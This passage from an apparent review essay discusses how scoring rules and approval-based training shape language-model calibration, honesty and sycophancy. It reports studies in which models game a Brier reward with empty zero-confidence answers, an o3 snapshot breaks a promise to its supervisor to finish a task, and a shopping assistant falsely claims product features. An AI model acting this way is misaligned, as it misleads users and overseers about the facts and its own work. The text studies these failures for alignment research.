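| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and confidence is scored with log loss, a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward to 5 points would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward does remove the incentive to answer wrongly under any proper scoring rule whose penalties have an upper limit, such as the Brier score.

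They tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown mix of five options and predicted the next one. The prompt allowed an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log term, the model gave that answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time. On more realistic questions, the log term did little harm. The model got 59.5% right with it, compared with 62.1% with the Brier term.

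A model can learn the trick without a hint from the prompt. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer those realistic questions and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward for its content. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its Brier loss and accuracy were both 0.00. So a model that chooses what it is scored on can get a perfect score under a strictly proper rule without answering any questions.

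Another solution is to let someone else pick the question. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph, which a reader then used to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. The question came from a fixed dataset, so a deliberate error would only mislead the reader and lower the reward. But this training also rewards the model for its effect on someone's beliefs, which some researchers consider dangerous in itself.

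### What the extra term changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

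| Training | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. In a similar experiment on mathematics, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7% and the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

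The model trained only on right answers nearly always gave a confidence above 90%. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so users couldn't use it to judge which answers to trust. The model seemed well calibrated on one common-sense dataset, but only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

The comparison is a little unfair to this model, since it had never practised stating a confidence and the researchers simply added a request for one to the end of its answer. But when they trained a separate classifier to judge the same model's answers, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.07. The written solutions evidently contained clues about when they were wrong, and the model's stated confidence did not reflect them. Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty first lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Its stated confidence improved substantially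 only when training rewarded calibration.

But the improvement is uneven, and a calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several incompatible answers to one question from those datasets, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 1. By Joyce's argument, the model could have made such confidences more accurate without learning anything new about the question.

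### Five rules and five forecasters

A model answering forecasting questions can't choose which claims to make, because someone else sets the questions, and events determine the answers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about the news. One was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. An automatic resolver then used later reports to establish what had happened. All the events were over before training began, so the forecasts could not have influenced them.

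The researchers trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper rule as its reward, and tested them on 965 further questions. The rules were log loss, the Brier score, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The beta rules differ from the Brier score in Levinstein's weights on decision thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds near 1/8, and Beta(8,8) concentrates weight near 1/2, with over a thousand times as much at 0.5 as at 0.1.

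| Reward | Brier loss | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The ranking column gives the probability that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

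All five rules improved the forecasts, though not by a huge amount. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so someone who gave every question a probability of 0.285 would have a Brier loss of 0.204. The original model already did better. Turtel and colleagues estimate that under every rule except Beta(8,8), more than half of the improvement came from removing bias, a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Under Beta(8,8), better use of information contributed about as much as removing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original, apparently because they had learned that the events people ask about usually don't happen. That pattern is real and useful, but applying it requires no insight into any particular event.

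Every rule gives the true probability the best expected score, so with unlimited data and time, training would lead every forecaster to it. These models trained for only 200 steps, so they could still differ. At each step, the training program sampled eight forecasts per question and strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored above the group's average, by an amount that depended on the rule. Under log loss, a forecast of 0.10 for an event that happened scores 1.61 more than a forecast of 0.02. Moving from 0.50 to 0.58, also eight percentage points, adds only 0.15. So log loss corrects mistakes at the low end about eleven times as strongly as mistakes in the middle, while the Brier score corrects them about twice as strongly. Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes between low probabilities, which may be why the forecaster trained with it did worst on questions where low probabilities were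 usually right.

The small differences in the table shouldn't be taken too seriously, because most of them rest on a single training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the order changed. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier loss, at 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the ranking scores were identical. Using a statistical model, they still estimated that the Brier reward led to better use of information and the log reward to less noise and bias. But the information advantage doesn't show up in the average ranking scores, so that estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The conditions also used very different amounts of computation, because the longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest. And the study covers one base model, one set of questions and one shared group of training settings.

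### Trained for accuracy, or wanting it

A reward that doesn't fully determine a model's forecasts is even less likely to determine what the model wants, if it wants anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a bottle cap to show that something can be optimized for a purpose without pursuing it. The cap's designer searched for a shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself isn't trying to do anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a standard it represents. The training process does this, but the network it produces may or may not.

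Even if a network pursues an objective, it may not be the one it was trained on. Suppose a program learns to walk through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we can't tell which from its training record. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might walk to a chair. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but some people choose not to have children.

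A forecaster might aim at the true probability, at whatever the resolver will conclude, or at a high reward, and all three objectives fit the training record equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people can defend rival theories of what AI systems will want in the same way, by arguing that a system with the proposed motive would do well in training.

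Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in particular is an unlikely aim. Reward strengthens whatever led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so those routines grow stronger. It may later work out that pressing a certain button produces reward, but its past has given it no reason to press the button. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with high reward, such as a clean floor, so this selection doesn't show that reward is the aim.

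This argument counts equally against the idea that scoring forecasts creates a desire for accuracy. A model may reach a good forecast by checking how often similar events have happened and discounting predictions from those with a stake in the outcome. Rewarding the forecast strengthens these habits, neither of which requires the model to think about being accurate.

Damani and colleagues found a habit of this sort in one of their models, which had a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model did badly on questions about other subjects. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an apparently random number in the space for the answer. A model that wanted to be right would have written down the answer it had just worked out. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model to avoid this habit raised its accuracy from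 43.8% to 49.8%.

In a later note, Turner restricts his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, which include the methods that Damani and Turtel used. But he says that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has read a great deal about tests, graders and rewards, so it may already reason about them when training begins, and training could strengthen that reasoning.

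### Three forecasters with the same record

Imagine three forecasters that earn the same reward on every training question. One is an instrument, which turns evidence into probabilities and wants nothing. The truth-seeker wants its credences to fit the facts, and the score-seeker wants a high score. Their conduct would differ mainly where the score and the facts come apart, or where someone has to go and get the evidence:

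| Situation | Instrument | Truth-seeker | Score-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will grade the forecast | Forecasts as usual | Takes the usual care | Has no reason to take care |
| The grader has the wrong answer on file | Follows the evidence, unless it has absorbed the grader's mistakes | Follows the evidence | Gives the answer on file |
| Useful evidence is one search away | Uses what it has | Searches | Searches if it expects a better score |
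| The list of outcomes is unprotected | Ignores the list | Reads the list | Reads it, or changes it to match the forecast |

In the last row, testers could mistake reading the list of outcomes for cheating. The list is an excellent way to find out what happened, so the truth-seeker has as much reason to read it as the score-seeker does. They differ only in whether they would change the list. A real instrument might also search out of habit.

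A model that exploits a flaw in its reward isn't necessarily a score-seeker either. The one that gave empty answers at a confidence of 0 could have learned to do so without any idea of a score, since training strengthened whatever behavior was rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always tells the testing software to skip difficult tests, which may be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about rewards.

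To detect score-seeking, the same team changed what a model believed about its graders. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool.

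The researchers used snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A copy of a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the earlier snapshot more honest than it had been before, so they may have made promise-keeping more salient in general. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier snapshot to 78 in the late one.

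Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. The late snapshot came close to that when it kept its promise, and gave up the task, in 91% of the cases where honesty was supposedly rewarded. So reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, the case Turner had left open, can make the model sensitive to what graders reward. This is evidence that training can produce something like the score-seeker in the table. It doesn't show that training forecasters under a proper scoring rule turns them into score-seekers, because the run didn't train o3 that way.

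### Prediction without aims

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks developers should deliberately build AI that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would generate theories about its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues worry that a capable system with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and gain power. This includes the goal of predicting accurately, since a forecaster could improve its record by controlling the events it predicts.

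*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which comes in degrees. Its authors would limit the goals and the means while letting intelligence grow. They all work at LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which starts with the data. Ordinary pretraining presents "a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds" as text to imitate. LawZero's system would record that a certain magazine made this claim on a certain date, and treat the statement about goldfish as a separate, hidden fact whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as direct observations.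 If people would repeat the three-second story just as often whether or not it was true, a thousand repetitions are no evidence for it. One experiment in which goldfish remember their training after a month should count for much more.

The Predictor's target is the probability a perfect reasoner would assign, given its starting assumptions and all of this data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates that probability and isn't influenced by the effects its answers will have.

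The training has to be what they call consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which version of the Predictor is kept. Developers couldn't choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, because that might favour one that had made events easier to predict. They could still add the new outcomes to the dataset for a later training run. Scoring forecasts of events that are already over, as Turtel and colleagues did, seems compatible with this condition. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that the predictor at the base of his system isn't trained by reinforcement learning.

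#### The safety bound

Training without a harmful incentive could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling a safety filter that the steps of a dangerous plan are harmless. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

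The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. R is plausibly tiny, because few random patterns of error would add up to a plan. The dispute is about C. Hubinger worries that training might favour networks that pursue goals, because pursuing goals helps them do well. Such networks could then be much more common among the results of training than among random networks. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards a prediction for its effects, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations. That is a reason to expect C to be small, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving one.

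#### Whether the Predictor would find the truth

The system also has to be accurate, which depends on whether the Predictor explains what people write largely by what is true. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can account for many reports, but they acknowledge that this premise needs testing. A shared myth can also account for many reports, and in Krestnikov's experiments, small models showed hardly any preference for correct solutions over an equally systematic false rule. Direct observations should distinguish the true explanation from the false one, so the approach looks strongest where measurements are plentiful and weakest on subjects known mainly from other people's opinions.

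Bengio and colleagues have specified the requirements for a procedure that sorts claims from observations, but not yet the procedure itself. Many of their guarantees about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. They emphasize that the training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the model closer to it. The five forecasters that Turtel and colleagues trained also shared a single best solution, but they still differed noticeably after 200 steps.

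#### A scientist who isn't curious

*The Case for Scientist AI*, on LawZero's website, describes the Predictor as having "a single overarching aim", to model the world accurately and neutrally. In Hubinger's terms, this is a purpose, like the bottle cap's, rather than a goal. The Predictor's internal states would have the function of being true, which is what Hofweber and colleagues require for belief, but it would not treat accuracy as an end. The retired scientist reruns her analysis because she wants to know whether she was right, whereas the Predictor would do so only if someone asked.

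For many purposes that is an advantage. A doctor seeking a second opinion needs a well-calibrated probability that doesn't depend on who is asking, and the instrument is reliable partly because it is indifferent to her reaction. It has no score to protect and no reason to tamper with a list of outcomes. If it works as intended, it would be safer to rely on than a truth-seeker that might go to great lengths to satisfy its curiosity.

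The drawback is that something other than the Predictor has to seek out evidence. Bengio and colleagues assign this to ordinary software around the Predictor, which would use the Predictor's probabilities to choose experiments and would check proposed actions for likely harm. Developers can inspect that software more easily than a network's weights, but they also have to decide in advance which questions are worth investigating. If the Predictor has poor evidence about a medicine, its probabilities will accurately reflect that uncertainty, but it will do nothing to reduce it.

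## What training on human approval rewards

Approval-based fine-tuning rewards the answers people prefer, so a false answer gets as much reward as a true one if raters like them equally.

### How approval changes a model's answers

The language model learns to earn a high score from the reward model, but the training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

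The usual reward model, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a number and assumes that only the difference between two numbers matters. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The language model then learns to maximise

average reward − β × drift.

The drift is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of ln(new probability / old probability). It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The penalty weight β determines how much drift costs. As *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains, the best probabilities under this objective have a simple form:

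new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model answers a question with a true, hedged statement 70% of the time and a pleasing falsehood 30% of the time. The true answer has a reward of 0, the falsehood has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The true answer's weight is then 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7, and the falsehood's is 0.3 × e² = 2.22. Dividing 0.7 by the sum of the two weights gives the true answer a probability of about 24%, down from 70%.

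| Penalty weight β | True, hedged answer | Pleasing falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 96% |

With β at 0.5, a model that always gave the falsehood would get the full reward of 1 minus a drift penalty of 0.60, for a net reward of 0.40. The 24–76 mixture gets a net reward of 0.54.

The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, whether or not the starting model was accurate. If the starting model generates the false claim that a goldfish's memory lasts seconds, the penalty makes it harder for training to correct the error. Reward can also make true answers more likely. If the true answer had the reward of 1 in this example, its probability would rise from 70% to 95%.

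A model that starts out confident of the truth changes less. If the falsehood started at a probability of 1%, the same training would raise it only to 7%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often exactly when answers that agree have a higher average value of e^(reward/β) than answers that correct the user.

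This condition can hold even when corrections have the higher average reward. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers receive 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, receives 3. The agreeing answers then average 0.3. Training makes them less common when β is 2 but more common when β is 0.5, because at the lower value the charming answer outweighs all the others. These results describe ideal training with unlimited data, which real training only approximates.

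### Why approval is not a proper scoring rule

A proper scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened, whereas approval depends on what a rater thinks of the statement, often before anyone knows the outcome. If raters reward answers close to their own opinion, a model earns the most reward by reporting the raters' credence, whatever its own credence is.

Raters who sometimes check the facts can still reward exaggeration. Suppose they check a fraction k of claims and deduct the Brier loss for each one they check. For the rest, they simply like confidence, and a stated probability of r earns r points. If the model's credence is p, its expected reward is

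−k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + (1 − k)r,

which is highest at r = p + (1 − k)/(2k), or at 1 if that sum is greater than 1. For a model with a credence of 0.6:

| Share of claims checked | Best stated probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.73 |
| 55% or less | 1 |

The report that earns the most approval matches the model's credence only if raters can check the claim and care whether it is true. Even these conditions are not quite enough when raters only choose between two answers. Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true, and raters who know the facts always prefer the stated probability that came closer. An answer given with certainty beats one given with 70% confidence in seven comparisons out of ten, so the reward model learns to favour certainty. Each choice records which answer was better but not by how much, so it loses the Brier score's heavy penalty for confident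 mistakes. To reward honest doubt, raters would have to judge whether the confidence suited the evidence.

### How much raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied result of rewarding approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The incident shows that a widely used product can become sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often raters prefer flattery.

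*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out which features of an answer win human approval. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. When the team selected more strongly for answers with a high predicted reward, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

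Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less common on the rest.

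So the reward favoured correction on most questions, even though users were pushing for the wrong answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reached a similar view from human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so they graded both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

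| Dataset | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, is the worrying exception. HH-RLHF uses paid workers to play the user, and Community Alignment studies differences in values among people recruited in five countries.

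The Chatbot Arena result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer answers that confirm it. This is only suggestive, since the three datasets differ in many other ways. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the strongest claim about approval training, that no amount of preference data can remove the pull toward agreement, because the fault lies in the structure of the signal. The datasets count against this claim, because the pull nearly vanished in one with different raters and instructions, though more data of the same kind may well not help.

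A weak preference can still have a large effect. If raters prefer a falsehood to the truth in 60% of comparisons, its reward is 0.41 points higher. In the earlier example, that would raise the falsehood's share of answers from 30% to 49% with β at 0.5, and to 96% with β at 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe another way for a mild bias to spread. When a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement is rewarded for good reasons, but a model trained on that dataset may learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

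### The shopping assistant

Approval training does the clearest harm where customers can't check what the model tells them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant in an online shop that offers three versions of a product. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner, but sees only the prices. The assistant also sees each product's features.

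The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. In one, the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature; in another, that it lacked the feature; and in the third, the list didn't include this information. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it was suitable. They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after fine-tuning for immediate customer satisfaction. A separate language model classified each reply by whether the assistant said the product had the feature, said it didn't, or left the matter uncertain.

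The share of replies in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the fact was unknown and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was unfavourable. Since the three versions were equally common, we can calculate how often Llama-3-8b had information to support a "yes". It did for 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards, barely more than the 33% that would result from saying yes to everyone.

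In one scenario, the customer needs a HEPA filter and wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner that has one. Before training, the model correctly recommends a $302 vacuum. After training, it recommends a $268 vacuum that "may meet your requirement", although its filter type isn't listed.

That reply is close to what the paper calls paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points after training, and unverified claims rose by 55.6. The drop in the value of the customer's purchase associated with paltering also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale. On two other sets of questions, covering advice and politics, the increases in these behaviours were only about 4 to 10 points. These labels are weaker evidence than the counts of false claims, because a language model assigned them, and people who labelled a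 sample of replies agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

### Whether belief or reporting changed

Liang and colleagues conclude that training mostly changed whether the models reported which products had which features, rather than whether they kept track of it. To measure a model's credence that a product had a feature, they asked it a multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token of its reply. After training, the models claimed features far more often even when this credence was low.

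To measure how loosely claims follow credences, the paper defines a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the model's average credence in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average credence in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of all its credences, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between credence and claim.

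Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 that each of 50 products has a feature and 0.1 that each of another 50 does. If it says yes to the first 50 and no to the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says yes to 40 of the second group, m₁ is 0.54, m₀ is 0.1, s is 0.4 and q is 0.9, so r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. In the shopping experiment, training raised the index by 0.285.

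The index is reliable only if it measures the model's credence accurately. The multiple-choice question allows only yes or no, while the record of what the assistant told the customer also allows "uncertain". If the list doesn't mention the filter, neither yes nor no is right, and the model's probability may reflect a guess about vacuum cleaners in general. The question also looks like an exam, and training to please customers may not have affected how the model answers exams. In that case, the experiment shows that the model answers differently in two settings, and calling one of those answers its belief requires a further argument. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

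A correlation also can't identify indifference to truth. Two salesmen might say yes to nearly every customer, though one has never looked at the stock list and the other knows it by heart and lies whenever he needs to. In Harry Frankfurt's terms, the first is a bullshitter and the second a liar, but both have an index near 1. The paper uses the sign of r to pick out liars, since a model that always says the opposite of what it believes has a correlation of −1, but hardly any liar lies about everything.

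An honest speaker can have an index above 0, too. If someone's credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and they say yes whenever a statement is more likely true than not, the correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If their credences hardly vary, there is little for their claims to correlate with. This lack of variation probably affects the paper's figure of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, which comes only from scenarios where the information was unfavourable. That figure also doesn't match the correlation reported with it, −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 by the paper's formula.

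The counts of false claims are better evidence, because they don't depend on a measure of belief. When the list showed that a product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b told the customer so 61.9% of the time before training and 25.8% afterwards. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the drop, since the fact was in the prompt. But the model hadn't become completely indifferent to the truth, because it still claimed the feature less often when the list ruled it out than when the list didn't mention it.

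### Whether truth carries a gradient

Some critics think approval training inherently leads to this kind of result. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which depends on whether an answer is true. DeVilling calls this "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer does not change its reward. The essay offers examples rather than new data. In one, a user asks when a parcel will arrive, and a model with no access to shipping records answers three to five business days.

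DeVilling is right in one sense. A reward model receives only the question and the answer, so it gives "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" the same reward whether the parcel is on the van or lost. The same is true of human raters who have no way to check where the parcel is.

But training works on habits, which affect answers to many questions. If looking up the tracking number usually leads to answers that raters prefer, training will strengthen the habit of looking it up. Training then pushes the model towards truthful answers as long as raters recognise the truth often enough, and the evidence suggests that they often do. Truthful answers won more comparisons in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and reward models favoured correction on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested. The measurements warrant a little caution, though. *Training language models to follow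 instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, thanks two researchers for pointing out that an automatic measure of truthfulness had overstated the gains from this training.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a reward ignores a form of honesty. They took a small model that had already learned to admit when its attempts failed and trained it 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average they admitted 63%, compared with 68% before training. Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could lead a model to admit more or fewer of its failures.

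With no gradient, honesty drifted in both directions. But the reward pushed both shopping assistants strongly toward saying yes. This made them more accurate about products that had the feature and much less accurate about products that lacked it, where the truth was unwelcome.

DeVilling's description therefore fits best where raters can't check a claim and have reason to hope it is true, as customers do in a shop. The reply is strongest where raters know the answer or can look it up, and have no stake in the result. Model size doesn't seem to settle the matter. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which tests models of up to 70 billion weights, blames alignment training for a tendency to depart from a supplied text without telling the user. In contrast, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector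 to pass suspect answers to a simulated rater who preferred the truth. When the detector was highly sensitive, they found that undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion weights to 14% in one with 405 billion.

DeVilling's second point is harder to answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions, and 35 of those answers are right. Its credences are perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, users can't tell that it was unsure. Raters who prefer confident prose reward this. DeVilling would train raters to penalise confidence that the evidence doesn't justify, and suggests comparing how confident an answer sounds with how much evidence supports it. Raters could do this without knowing the right answer, but they would need some idea of what evidence the model had.

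### Rewarding honesty without knowing the answer

Another approach is to compute a reward from the model's own answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 to get honest survey answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

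People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, because they treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. Each of them should therefore expect the average prediction of how common their opinion is to be too low, which makes the opinion they actually hold the best one to report.

In the new version, the respondents are 64 answers that one model gives to the same true-or-false question after a user has stated an opinion. Suppose the user thinks that goldfish forget everything within seconds. Every response includes a prediction that 60% will agree with the user, but only 40% do. Agreeing then earns ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and disagreeing earns ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. A second part of the reward increases as a response's prediction gets closer to the actual percentages. Both parts are calculated from the answers and predictions alone, without checking whether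 the user is right about goldfish.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group of responses, one that copies the user earns less on average than an honest one. The proof treats the 64 responses as rational agents with private opinions, and it doesn't show that training will make the model more honest. The reward would be the same if every response reported the opposite of what it believed, so they rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

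In one experiment, SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained on 800 questions and tested on another 100. Adding the user's opinion to a question changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy on questions that included an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly did about as well. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers did slightly better, with 1% of answers changing, and used about an eightieth of the computation.

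It is less clear whether the truth serum caused the drop in sycophancy. When the researchers rewarded only the predictions, which doesn't directly favor any answer, sycophancy fell almost as much. They had also told the model in the prompt that it would earn a reward for surprisingly common answers, and this instruction alone may have discouraged it from copying the user. The effect also varied between models. Of five models with 3 to 4 billion weights, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on the true-or-false questions, and for Phi-3 the researchers used the correct answers to choose which snapshot to keep.

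A related method from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards answers for how well they help predict other models' answers. It restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in deliberately harmful fine-tuning, even when a model with only 135 million parameters calculated the reward.

Methods like these reward honesty rather than accuracy. If a model believes the goldfish myth, the truth serum rewards it for stating it. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their gains in accuracy depended on the model's beliefs being mostly correct.

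### A separate reward for confessing

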